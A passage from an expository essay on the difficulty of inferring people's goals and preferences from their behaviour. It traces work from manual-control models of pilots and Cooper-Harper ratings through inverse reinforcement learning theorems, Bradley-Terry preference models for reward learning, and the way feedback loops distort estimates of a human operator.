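$$\frac{W}{2K}\cdot\frac{1+\sin K\tau}{\cos K\tau}$$

The error is lowest when $K\tau = \cos K\tau$, at $K\tau = 0.739$. For a 0.2-second delay, the best gain is 3.7 per second, with a phase margin of 48 degrees. Raising the gain to 3.9 increases the error by less than half a percent.

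Changing the machine can expose the analyst's mistake. If an engineer doubles the sensitivity of the stick, an operator who had no delay but disliked using the stick would keep the same gain between error and stick, so the loop's crossover frequency would double. Real operators halve their gain, which keeps the crossover frequency the same. The analyst would have to conclude that the operator now dislikes using the stick four times as much, since the inferred weight rises from 0.065 to 0.26. A fixed delay explains the recordings at both sensitivities without any change in the person. However, a dislike of seeing the dot move fast explains them too, since a person with that preference would also halve their gain.

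The full frequency response gives another warning. As Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, summarise Kalman's result, a rule is optimal only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the loop's components. For costs that penalise the machine's state and the stick separately, this means that at every frequency

$$|1 + Y_pY_c| \ge 1$$

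At the crossover frequency, $Y_pY_c$ has magnitude one, so the condition requires a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. McRuer and Krendel's fitted loops had margins of 41 degrees for rate control and 29 degrees for acceleration control. No cost function of this kind therefore makes those operators optimal unless the model also includes their limits. An analyst who fitted only a gain would not have found that the margins were too small.

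### The calculation applied to pilots

Obermayer and Muckler, working at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation under a NASA contract, were among the first to apply Kalman's problem to recordings of people. They hypothesised that operators minimise the same cost function on every machine, even though they change their control rule from one machine to the next. If so, the cost function would unify many different operator models.

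They took linear models that other researchers had already fitted to human tracking, combined each with the equations of the machine being controlled, and solved the optimal control equations backwards for the weights. Two steps affected the answer before they used any data. First, they left out the operator's reaction delay because the method could not handle it and because they considered it inadvertent rather than part of the operator's attempt to track well. Second, the equations could determine only $n$ weights for a system with $n$ state variables, so they fixed the weight on the control at 1 and assumed that people attach no importance to combinations of state variables.

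For simple position control, they treated the operator's lag as part of the machine. If $K$ is now the operator's gain divided by the lag, and $a$ is one over the lag, the weight on error comes out as

$$q = K(K + 2a)$$

When $K$ is large compared with $a$, a constant weight implies a nearly constant $K$. Jerome Elkind and C. D. Forgie had reported something close to that in 1959. Obermayer and Muckler found this encouraging, but their own table is less encouraging, with inferred weights ranging from 6.8 to 507 across thirteen target signals from Elkind's data.

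On the more complicated systems, some of the weights were negative, as if the operator wanted a larger deviation. All eight of the models that J. J. Adams had fitted to people on a rate machine gave a negative weight for the third state variable. Obermayer and Muckler did not believe that people wanted this. They suspected that the fitted models had left out weak responses to higher derivatives of the error. When they added a moderate response of this kind to one model, every weight could be positive with the other constants unchanged. The original model might have matched the stick movements well enough for most purposes, but the inferred goal depended on a response that whoever fitted the model had considered unnecessary.

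The study generally had only one subject per condition, and Obermayer and Muckler called it exploratory. Their most useful criticism was that telling subjects in tracking experiments to keep the error small does not specify how much stick movement to accept, or whether a fast-moving error is worse than a slow one. Until experimenters specified this, Obermayer and Muckler wrote, the field would be studying "various different subjects doing various different tasks at their own whimsy". So experimenters knew only the main part of the goal, which they had set, and the operator filled in the rest.

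In 1960, T. Leonard varied the constants in published operator models to see whether other values would have given a smaller mean-squared error. The trained operators were close to the minimum except in controlling the ailerons of a simulated F-80 fighter, where the subject had controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on pitch. From the aileron data alone, this person would seem unskilled or indifferent, but they may have decided that pitch was more important.

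It can be hard to infer even how much worse a person considers a large error than a small one. Obermayer and Muckler cite S. Sherman's 1958 proof that, when signals follow a normal distribution, the predictor with the smallest mean-squared error is also the best under any symmetrical penalty that rises with the size of the error. Someone who finds a large error disastrous should then make the same predictions as someone who finds it only a little worse than a small one. The sums of sine waves that experimenters often used as targets are close to normally distributed. But the proof concerns prediction alone, so adding a penalty on stick movement could make the two people behave differently.

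### How engineers chose the weights

The optimal control model needed cost weights to make predictions. Kleinman divided them into objective weights, which the experimenter or designer specifies, and subjective weights, which the operator adopts. He thought the instructions might be enough to set the weights in simple tasks, but that in complex tasks engineers might have to adjust them until the model matched the data or give people a questionnaire. He expected the subjective weights to be the hardest part of describing economic objectives with a quadratic cost, especially because people would have different objectives.

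More than one goal may fit the same data. Davidson and Schmidt compared four optimal control models on the same three tracking tasks. Three of the models used the usual penalty on the stick's speed and did not penalise its position. The fourth, which R. A. Hess had proposed in 1976, represented the lag separately and penalised the stick's position instead of its speed. The weights on position, chosen to match people's error scores, were 0.034 on the rate machine, 0.01 on the acceleration machine and 0.0012 on the position machine.

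Some of that variation may reflect what a given stick movement does on each machine. Still, the same people under the same instruction were modelled as disliking either fast movements or large ones, depending on where the model represented their muscles. Davidson and Schmidt's model matched the measurements better than Hess's did, which is a reason to prefer its description of behaviour. The better match is weaker evidence about what people disliked, because the penalty on speed was tuned to represent a physical lag.

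The model's other constants had a similar problem. Phatak and Weinert (1973), in *Identifiability of the optimal control model for the human operator*, examined which of these constants could be determined from measured data. In 1976, they and two colleagues published a method for identifying a modified version of the model. Vanwijk and Kok (1977), in *Theoretic aspects of the identification of the parameters*, dropped the assumption that operators are optimal and tried to estimate the feedback rule, the filter, the observation noise and the motor noise directly. They showed that the two kinds of noise cannot be separated using the statistics of an operator's inputs and outputs.

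A simplified case shows why. Suppose someone responds to an error $x$ with

$$u = -K(x + v_y) + v_u$$

where $v_y$ is an error of perception and $v_u$ an error of movement. If the two errors are independent, the random part of the stick position has variance $K^2V_y + V_u$. With a gain of 2, a perceptual variance of 1 and a perfectly steady hand give a total of 4. So do a perceptual variance of 0.5 and a movement variance of 2. An experimenter could measure the person's eyesight separately, but the tracking record contains only the total.

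Mulder and colleagues cite Kok and van Wijk's later thesis for the view that optimal control models of people have too many parameters to validate experimentally. This is a fair criticism of fitting all the parameters to one recording, but it seems too strong for cases like Baron and Kleinman's hovering aircraft, where the human constants came from another task. A model can make testable predictions with constants taken from other experiments, even if no single experiment could have supplied them all. But someone who wants to learn a preference from behaviour cannot take its value from elsewhere in the same way, because the preference is what they are trying to estimate.

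### Thirteen flights and thirteen costs

Modern methods have not removed the ambiguity. In *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning*, Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2023) wanted to learn a drone pilot's cost function during flight, so that an assistant could suggest routes suited to the pilot's skill and preferences. As a first test, they replaced the human pilot with a program that was exactly optimal for a known quadratic cost. The program received the full state of a real quadcopter and sent it velocity commands.

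This should be about the easiest case possible, because the pilot had no delay, no noise and no false beliefs. Town and colleagues also gave the algorithm the locations of the zero entries in the cost, and added small oscillations to the commands so that the recordings would contain enough information. Over 13 flights of 200 seconds each, the algorithm recovered the pilot's feedback gains almost perfectly, with an average error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But it produced a different cost function for each flight, often far from the true one, and the result depended on its random starting guess.

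The cause is the structure of the machine. For small movements, a quadcopter behaves like several independent machines, and Town and colleagues cite a theorem by Frédéric Jean and Sofya Maslovskaya that such systems admit several costs. Suppose that the pilot's cost has one part for height and another for sideways position:

$$(q_1x_1^2 + r_1u_1^2) + \lambda\,(q_2x_2^2 + r_2u_2^2)$$

Each part has its own error and its own control, so the best gains are $\sqrt{q_1/r_1}$ and $\sqrt{q_2/r_2}$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. A pilot who cares ten times more about height than about sideways position would fly the same way as one with the reverse priority.

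Any of the thirteen costs could be used to imitate the pilot on this aircraft. They could lead to different actions when the two aims conflict, such as when low battery power forces a choice between holding height and holding position. To learn $\lambda$, an observer needs to see the pilot face such a choice. Human pilots face one more often than the program did because their attention is limited. The F-80 pilot's loose control of the ailerons may have been informative for this reason, although the same pattern could arise if pitch was harder to control.

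Town and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions still need testing with human pilots. Their experiment is most useful as a lower limit on how hard it is to recover a goal from behavior, since a person whose responses are delayed and noisy will not be easier to interpret than a program without delays or noise.

### What the theorems in reward learning allow

Ng and Russell found the same kind of ambiguity in 2000 for decisions among a finite set of actions. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, let $\gamma$ be the discount on future rewards, and suppose that the person takes action $a_1$ in every state. This behaviour is optimal for a list of state rewards $R$ exactly when

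$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0$$

for every other action $a$. Zero satisfies the condition, as does any constant reward, and so does any positive multiple of a solution. Ng and Russell proposed choosing rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty on large rewards. That yields an answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher. Obermayer and Muckler's decision to set the cross-weights to zero had the same standing.

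Random errors can help an observer infer a person's goal if the observer knows how the errors arise. When someone always chooses A over B, the observer learns only that A is better, but when a noisy-rational person with $\beta = 1$ chooses A 73% of the time, the observer can work out that A's reward is higher by 1.

In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch worked out how far this goes for sequences of actions. They assumed that the person follows the version of Ziebart's rule for environments with chance events, and that the observer knows $\beta$, the discount and the person's exact probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking each action in each state. The rewards that fit are then all those of the form

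$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,E[v(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $v$ can be any function at all. So unlimited data from one environment leave one free number for every state.

The free numbers work like the bonus for correcting errors on the rate machine. Suppose a commuter can reach work through a railway station or by bus. If we ignore discounting, adding 5 to the reward for arriving at the station and subtracting 5 for leaving it doesn't change either route's total, so the observer can't tell whether the commuter loves the station and hates leaving it or has no feelings about it.

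Observing a person in a different environment can reveal which goal they have. If the trains stop running and anyone who goes to the station has to stay there, a commuter who loves the station will still go. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same person under two different discounts, or in two environments that differ enough, can determine the reward up to a constant. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown in 2016 that an observer who can design the environments needs relatively few, because the number grows only logarithmically.

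These are strong results, and control engineers did something similar whenever they gave the same operator a new machine. But the theorems assume that the reward stays the same across environments and that the observer already has the right model of how the person chooses. The delayed operator shows how much the second assumption matters. When the model left out the delay, the apparent penalty on using the stick quadrupled as the stick's sensitivity doubled, and no fixed reward of the assumed kind would have fitted both recordings.

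### Can simplicity separate goals from mistakes?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that an observer cannot learn a person's limits and biases along with their goal from behaviour alone, even if the observer also prefers simple explanations. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to recover both $p$ and $R$.

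At least three explanations fit any behaviour. The person may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. They may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, and have the opposite reward. Or they may want nothing, and have a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Engineers had noticed the first possibility. Obermayer and Muckler remarked that a suitable cost function makes any control system optimal, even an unstable one. For example, an operator who follows the rule $u = -Kx$ minimises the cost $(u + Kx)^2$. Obermayer and Muckler avoided such cases by restricting the costs they would consider.

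Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity does not by itself rule out the three degenerate explanations. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Every explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each degenerate explanation consists of that program plus a few fixed lines, so it is among the simplest available, to within a constant that depends on the programming language.

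This does not prove that the true explanation is more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately, and less formally, that it is, because a true account of someone's goals and biases identifies which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and the behaviour itself does not contain that information. For example, two people could act identically even though only one of them regrets it. The argument is plausible, but no one knows how much longer the true account would be.

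One response is to look for the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour across many tasks. Rohin Shah and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2019. They assumed that a person has the same planner in every task, and added either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the person is close to optimal. In the tracking example, the delay is the simpler explanation, because a single value of 0.2 seconds accounts for the operator's gain at every stick sensitivity, whereas the effort explanation needs a new weight for each one.

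It does not remove the anti-rational explanation. An operator who wanted a large error but was reliably bad at getting one would behave, on every machine, like an operator who wanted a small error and was good at getting it. Describing the first operator takes little more than two extra minus signs. Control engineers never had to consider this possibility because they had given the instructions and believed that people were following them. In reward learning, tasks with known goals can also rule it out, as long as the planner does not change when the goal does. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions of this sort can solve the problem, but deny that the assumptions can be learned from observation.

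Outside the laboratory, the right assumption is often unclear. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists departures from rationality that do not look like a true preference with noise added, such as procrastination, addiction, and prejudice that people wish they did not have. An addict may want to continue and say so, but if the same person had never started, they would have wanted to stay that way. The post criticises cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a machine assists a human who is assumed to know the true reward. If what people say conflicts with what they do, the method provides no basis for favouring either.

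Under the post's proposal, a habit counts as a bias only if the person regards it as one at some level. Procrastination would usually qualify, but taking the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness would not, even though it breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. To apply this test, the observer has to ask people to judge their own behaviour, which again requires a questionnaire like Kleinman's and carries the risk that the wording of the questions will change the answers.

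## Do ratings and comparisons reveal what behaviour does not?

Aviation engineers had been giving pilots questionnaires for years because recordings of the stick and the aircraft did not show how hard the pilot had worked. McRuer and Krendel joke that pilots "toil, and spin, and talk", and add that for many systems what the pilots say matters most.

### Three questions for a test pilot

In *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Cooper and Harper (1969) combined several earlier scales into one that runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The pilot flies a specified task, such as a landing approach, and then answers up to three questions.

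| Question | Rating if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is the aircraft controllable? | 10 |
| Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? | 7, 8 or 9 |
| Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? | 4, 5 or 6 |

Three yeses lead to a rating of 1, 2 or 3. Within each group, the pilot picks the number whose description fits best. A 4 means the pilot can fly as well as desired with moderate compensation, while a 6 means even adequate flying takes extensive compensation. Compensation is the extra effort and attention a pilot uses to make up for the aircraft's faults.

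A pilot told to fly accurately will adapt to a bad aircraft and often fly it about as well as a good one, so accuracy often doesn't show which aircraft is better. Adapting leaves the pilot less capacity for navigating, talking on the radio and planning ahead. In a few studies, the amount of stick movement matched the ratings well, but Cooper and Harper point out that this works only if the aircraft demand equal mental effort.

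McRuer and Krendel describe an experiment by R. L. Stapleford and colleagues that separates accuracy from effort. Pilots controlled the bank angle of an aircraft while the experimenters varied its dutch roll, a combined yawing and rolling oscillation. The oscillation died out by itself in one version, but in the other two it grew unless the pilot suppressed it with a second control. Pilots controlled the bank angle in much the same way in all three versions, but they rated the mildly unstable one about 6 and the more unstable one about 8. An observer who studied only how they controlled the bank angle would have had no reason to prefer one version to another.

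Cooper and Harper wanted pilots to judge each aircraft in absolute terms for its intended use, not against the last one they had flown. They thought the concentration needed to fly each aircraft helped pilots forget the one before. Even so, pilots were reluctant to call anything excellent in case the next aircraft was better. The ratings also only put aircraft in order. The step from 3 to 4 is not necessarily as large as the step from 5 to 6, so Cooper and Harper warned engineers against relying on arithmetic with the ratings.

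Cooper and Harper traced most large disagreements between pilots to poorly specified experiments. In one programme, an airline pilot rated some aircraft 5 or 6 for a landing approach, meaning that their faults were tolerable. Speaking as a buyer rather than a pilot, he later remarked that his airline would not accept anything worse than 4½. Cooper and Harper also insisted on recording pilots' comments, because designers can't work out what to fix from a rating without the objections behind it.

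### Putting a number on effort

Much of the effort goes into anticipation. An operator with a lead time of $T_L$ seconds responds to $e + T_L\dot e$, the value the error $e$ would have in $T_L$ seconds if it kept changing at its present rate. McDonnell (1968), in *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities*, provided data on how ratings change with lead time. Anderson (1970), in *A New Approach to the Specification and Evaluation of Flying Qualities*, approximated these data with a straight line that adds 2.5 points to the rating for each second of lead, up to 3.25 points at 1.3 seconds. By this estimate, an aircraft that would otherwise be rated 2 is rated 4.5 if the pilot needs one second of lead.

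Ratings are still opinions, so engineers also looked for a measure of effort that did not depend on asking the pilot. In an experiment that McRuer and Krendel report, pilots did a main tracking task while also controlling an unstable machine. The equipment made this machine diverge faster while the error on the main task stayed below a set limit, and more slowly when the error exceeded it. The divergence rate settled at a value that showed how much capacity the main task left over. Dividing that value by the highest rate the pilot could manage with nothing else to do gives the spare capacity $X$, from 0 to 1.

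Spare capacity agreed very well with the ratings that pilots gave to the main tasks:

$$R \approx 10 - 8.3X$$

A pilot with half their capacity to spare would therefore give a rating of about 5.9. This is some of the best evidence that ratings measure something real about effort. However, McRuer and Krendel call the data limited, and the experiment was hard to run and to extend to other tasks.

The same line also helps predict an aircraft's rating from separate ratings of its pitch and roll control. The method multiplies the spare capacities that the two axes leave. If pilots rate each axis 3, each leaves a capacity of 0.84, and the product, 0.71, corresponds to a rating of 4.1. Two axes that are satisfactory separately therefore need improvement when one person controls both. Two axes rated 5 combine to give 7, which means the pilot can no longer perform adequately with a tolerable workload.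 McRuer and Krendel report a good overall fit to the available ratings.

### The Paper Pilot

Anderson, at the US Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory, wanted to predict a pilot's rating before anyone had flown the aircraft. The task was to hover over a spot in gusty air, and the data came from simulator experiments by Miller and Vinje, whose work also supplied the hovering test of the optimal control model. Anderson fitted this formula by eye:

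$$R = 1 + \frac{\sigma - 0.8}{0.8} + 2.5\,T_\theta + 1.0\,T_x$$

Here $\sigma$, a measure of how much the aircraft wanders, is the standard deviation of its position in feet plus ten times the standard deviation of its pitch rate in radians per second. $T_\theta$ and $T_x$ are the pilot's lead times in controlling pitch and position. The wandering term stays between 0 and 2.5, and the lead terms for pitch and position add at most 3.25 and 1.2 points.

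The formula separates two reasons for a poor rating: the pilot needs a lot of lead, or the aircraft wanders. One pilot hovered almost exactly as steadily as required but needed 0.76 seconds of lead in pitch. The formula gives 3.4, where the minimum is 1, and nearly all of the difference comes from the lead. The pilot's rating was 4. Another pilot, in a different aircraft, used only 0.14 seconds of lead in pitch but wandered so much that the formula's term for unsteadiness reached its maximum. The formula gives 4.7, and the pilot's rating was 5.

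To apply the formula to a new aircraft, Anderson had to know how a pilot would fly it. He assumed that pilots adjust their control to get the lowest rating they can. An extra second of pitch lead adds 2.5 points to the rating, while reducing $\sigma$ by 1 lowers it by 1.25, so the simulated pilot adds lead only as long as each extra tenth of a second reduces $\sigma$ by at least 0.2. James Dillow wrote a computer program called the Paper Pilot that did this calculation in about a minute per aircraft.

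Anderson called the assumption reasonable but unproven. Several pilots found it plausible when asked informally. The recordings also gave some evidence for it, since one pilot used less pitch lead than would have minimised the wandering and accepted noticeably worse performance. If the assumption is right, what pilots say they dislike also governs what they do. Reward learning makes a similar assumption when it fits one reward function to both demonstrations and comparisons.

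Some of the ratings that Anderson predicted with an analogue computer were very close to the pilot's. When the controls of one simulated aircraft had a lag of 0.1 seconds, the predicted rating was 4.1 and the pilot's was 4.0. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the predicted rating was 5.9 and the pilot's was 6.0. Anderson counted 81 cases, including data from other simulators and from flight, and listed 11 with an error of a point or more. That count makes the method look more accurate than it was, because 59 of the 81 cases came from the laboratory whose data Anderson had used to choose the formula.

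Several of the large errors concerned very bad aircraft. Two pilots gave an 8 to one that the method rated 4.7, and limits on each term kept any predicted rating from exceeding 7.95. The predictions could also be sensitive to small changes in the simulated pilot. Anderson could not find any settings with which the simulated pilot kept one aircraft stable, though the real pilot had rated it 6. Shortening the simulated pilot's delay by 0.04 seconds, an amount by which real people's delays can differ, changed the prediction to 3.5, a better rating than the real pilot gave.

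The effort that anticipation required also seemed to depend on the conditions. In a moving simulator, one pilot used much more lead in controlling position than the method predicted. The formula converts that pilot's measured behaviour into a rating of 4.9, but the actual rating was 3. Anderson suggested that feeling the motion had made anticipation easier. If so, the same behaviour took the pilot less effort in a moving cockpit than in a stationary one, and nobody could have learned this from the behaviour alone.

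Anderson proposed adding the predicted rating to the military specification for hovering aircraft. Manufacturers would then have designed aircraft to score well on a formula that predicted human approval, much as developers train language models against a reward model. Critics objected that no flight test could show whether an aircraft complied. Others applied the method to different aircraft, and *Paper pilot ponders supersonic transports* (1973) reports good agreement with in-flight measurements for a large delta-wing aircraft similar to Concorde. At Systems Technology, the company that McRuer ran, Teper reviewed the approach for the Air Force in *An Assessment of the "Paper Pilot"* (1972).

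In 1974, McRuer and Krendel were still cautious about pilot ratings in general. They wrote that the ratings had proved useful but that their development had an "artistic quality". Ratings combine several qualities of an aircraft, and the weight of each depends on the mission. Anderson's weights came from hovering, so they might not suit a bombing run or a landing. Testing this required experiments that recorded both the pilot's control behaviour and the pilot's opinion, and there had been very few.

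### What Bradley-Terry requires

People who train language models usually ask annotators for comparisons, not absolute ratings. Comparisons avoid the problem of one annotator's 4 being another's 6. But they do not show whether either response is acceptable, because the annotator has to choose one even when both are very bad. Cooper and Harper included their second and third questions to determine acceptability.

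The Bradley-Terry model also requires that every response have a position on a single scale, that the chance of a mistake depend only on the distance between two positions, and that it not matter which annotator answers. Researchers can test predictions that follow from these assumptions. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each gap is 1 when $\beta$ is 1. The gap between A and C is then 2, so people should choose A over C 88% of the time.

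Amos Tversky produced a well-known counterexample in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His five gambles ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning \$4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so some people chose the larger prize each time. When the same people compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and they chose the better chance. Their preferences therefore formed a circle, which no single scale can represent. Tversky selected eight of 18 students because they seemed likely to choose this way, so the result shows that such circles can happen but doesn't show that they are common.

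Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that much of the evidence for circular preferences fits people who have a consistent ranking at any moment but change it from one occasion to the next. This would preserve transitivity, but not necessarily the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each person one fixed scale.

Choices can also depend on what else is available. Suppose someone is undecided between hotels A and B. Adding a third hotel that is slightly worse than B in both price and reviews tends to make people choose B more often. The general noisy-rational formula rules this out, because it implies that adding an option leaves the odds between A and B unchanged.

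*Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that explains this effect as a sensible use of limited information. In the model, a person has a noisy impression of each option's overall value, makes noisy comparisons of single features, such as price, and chooses the option with the highest expected value given both. A hotel that clearly beats another on every feature is probably not a bad one, so the third hotel is some evidence in favour of B. Like the operator in the optimal control model, this person makes the best decision that imperfect perception allows.

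De Peuter and colleagues compared the models on four collections of human choices about hotels, cars, rental properties and the compactness of voting districts. They fitted each model to some of the choices and tested it on the rest. On three of the collections, the prediction loss of an extended version of their model was 4% to 6.5% lower than Bradley-Terry's. On the choices between cars, a simpler context-dependent model did best, with a loss 1.7% lower.

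The difference was much larger when De Peuter and colleagues used the fitted values to rank voting districts and compared the results with rankings that people had made separately. Bradley-Terry put about 58% of pairs in the same order as people did, and the team's basic model about 81%. These correspond to agreement scores of 0.16 and 0.62, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. A model can therefore predict choices nearly as well as another and still recover people's values much less accurately. Some of the gap may have other causes, since every model assumed that value was a weighted sum of features, and the team used prior knowledge to restrict their own model's settings.

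Comparisons also don't record how hard the choice was, so unanimous answers do not show how much better the winner is. Shen Li and colleagues addressed this in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) by using response times, since people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations based on three sets of human choices, adding response times helped an algorithm learn preferences from fewer questions. Response time is easier to record than spare capacity, although a slow answer might only mean that the text was long.

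### What are people judging in a clip?

When people compare two short clips of a robot or a game, the usual model assumes that they add up the reward in each clip. Suppose two cars use the same amount of fuel in their clips, but one is driving towards its destination and the other away from it. If the reward depends only on fuel, the sums are equal and, under this model, people should be indifferent.

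W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They suggested that people judge how good the decisions were, measured by regret, which is the amount of future reward lost by not acting optimally. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, write the two models as

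$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\xi) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t A^*(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where $\xi$ is a clip, $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. $A^*$ compares an action with the best one available. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other.

Knox and colleagues taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, so that the goal was known, and then had 50 of them make 1,812 comparisons between short clips. On comparisons held out from the fitting, the average loss was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, against 0.69 for guessing. The summed-reward model therefore typically gave a probability of about 54% to the choice a person made, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model described the choices better, but neither model came close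 to explaining all of them.

Regret assumes that the player will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues argue that people may instead judge an action by what they believe the player is capable of. In one of their examples, a player can take a safe route worth 0 or a risky one that leads to a further choice, where one action wins 10 and the other loses 10. The clips end before that choice, so both contain zero reward. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the three models predict very different answers:

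| What the person considers | Chance of preferring the risky clip |
|---|---|
| Reward shown in the clip | 50% |
| Regret, assuming perfect play afterwards | over 99.9% |
| Belief that the player will win 30% of the time | 2% |

In the last case, the risky route is worth $0.3\times10 - 0.7\times10 = -4$. In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the player's abilities and found that their preferences changed significantly. Their simulations also suggest that annotators often give less useful answers if they assume perfect play. Cooper and Harper had addressed a similar problem by recommending that pilots judge an aircraft by their own skill. But engineers sometimes asked test pilots to judge for the least skilled pilots who would fly it, and those ratings depend partly on what the test pilot believes about the other pilots.

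The regret model and the summed-reward model make the same prediction when people compare two complete responses to the same prompt. Regret subtracts the value of the best possible response from the reward of each, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. The choice of model matters more when people judge part of a conversation or a few steps of an agent's work.

### Whose preference is it?

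Cooper and Harper wanted engineers to study differences in skill by choosing pilots with different levels of experience and comparing their results. A standard reward model receives no information about who answered. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell call this kind of missing information hidden context. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity and any differences in instructions, such as when one group judges helpfulness and another judges harmlessness.

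They proved that ordinary preference learning with hidden context ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its score is 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its score is 0.7. The reward model puts B first, although most annotators prefer A. Without C, A would have come first. The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developer compared, as well as on what people want.

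Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that some hidden factor affects the judgements. They tested this on a well-known dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, judging each response by the low end of its range made the reward model less likely to score a harmful answer above a safe one.

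Some disagreements never appear in the data because the responses being compared are too similar. Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues studied 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If both responses reflect the same values, an annotator with different values cannot show this by choosing between them. Recording the annotator's identity would not help, because the missing information is about responses the annotator was never offered.

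### Useful rankings from a false model

Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton offer a strong defence of current practice in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2025). They argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, and that Bradley-Terry is one of several ways to do this. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response would win, without assuming Bradley-Terry, and used the predictions as rewards. In more than 12,000 experimental set-ups, these classifiers were competitive with Bradley-Terry models.

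Rankings can be useful even when the judgements behind them contain circles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yi Xu and colleagues found that language models acting as judges sometimes preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so the ranking of the models they judged depended on which model served as the common opponent. Such circles violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry formula. Even so, when Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry to the results, the rank correlation with a large public ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

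A reward that puts responses in the right order is enough for picking the best of several finished responses to one prompt. In reinforcement learning, the gaps between rewards also matter, because training maximises the average reward. Suppose that a bad answer has a reward of 0, a decent one 1 and an excellent one 3. A policy that gives a bad or an excellent answer with equal probability averages 1.5, more than a policy that always gives a decent answer. If the decent answer's reward were 2, the order of the answers would be the same, but the policy that always gives a decent answer would score higher. Finding out whether people would accept the gamble requires learning how far apart the answers are, and this is where the assumptions about human error matter.

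## What goes wrong when people are measured while they interact with the machine?

A pilot's stick movements change the error the pilot sees next. Similarly, when a chatbot trains on its users' ratings, those ratings help shape the answers the users rate later. An annotator who compares two finished essays, by contrast, changes neither of them. When a person and a machine influence each other, recordings that seem to describe the person may mostly describe the machine. Control engineers worked out how this happens in the tracking task and how to prevent it.

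### How the machine gets into the measurement

In compensatory tracking, two equations hold at every frequency:

$$e = i - Y_c\,c, \qquad c = Y_p\,e + n$$

The error $e$ is the forcing function $i$ minus the machine's output. The stick movement $c$ is the operator's response to the error plus the remnant $n$. Suppose an engineer has recordings of $e$ and $c$ from normal operation, and looks for the multiple of $e$ that best matches $c$. Without any remnant, this would be exactly $Y_p$. But the remnant moves the stick, the stick moves the machine, and the machine changes the error, so the error contains an echo of the operator's own noise. Solving the two equations makes the echo visible:

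$$e = \frac{i - Y_c\,n}{1+Y_pY_c}, \qquad c = \frac{Y_p\,i + n}{1+Y_pY_c}$$

The best match is the average product of $c$ and $e$ divided by the average square of $e$. The forcing function and the remnant are unrelated, so products of the two average out to zero, which leaves

$$\hat Y_p = \frac{Y_p\Phi_{ii} - Y_c^*\Phi_{nn}}{\Phi_{ii} + |Y_c|^2\Phi_{nn}}$$

Here $\Phi_{ii}$ and $\Phi_{nn}$ are the powers of the forcing function and the remnant, and the star reverses the machine's time shift. At a frequency where $Y_c = 1$ and the operator's true gain is 2, the formula gives these estimates:

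| Remnant power divided by forcing-function power | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| No forcing function | −1 |

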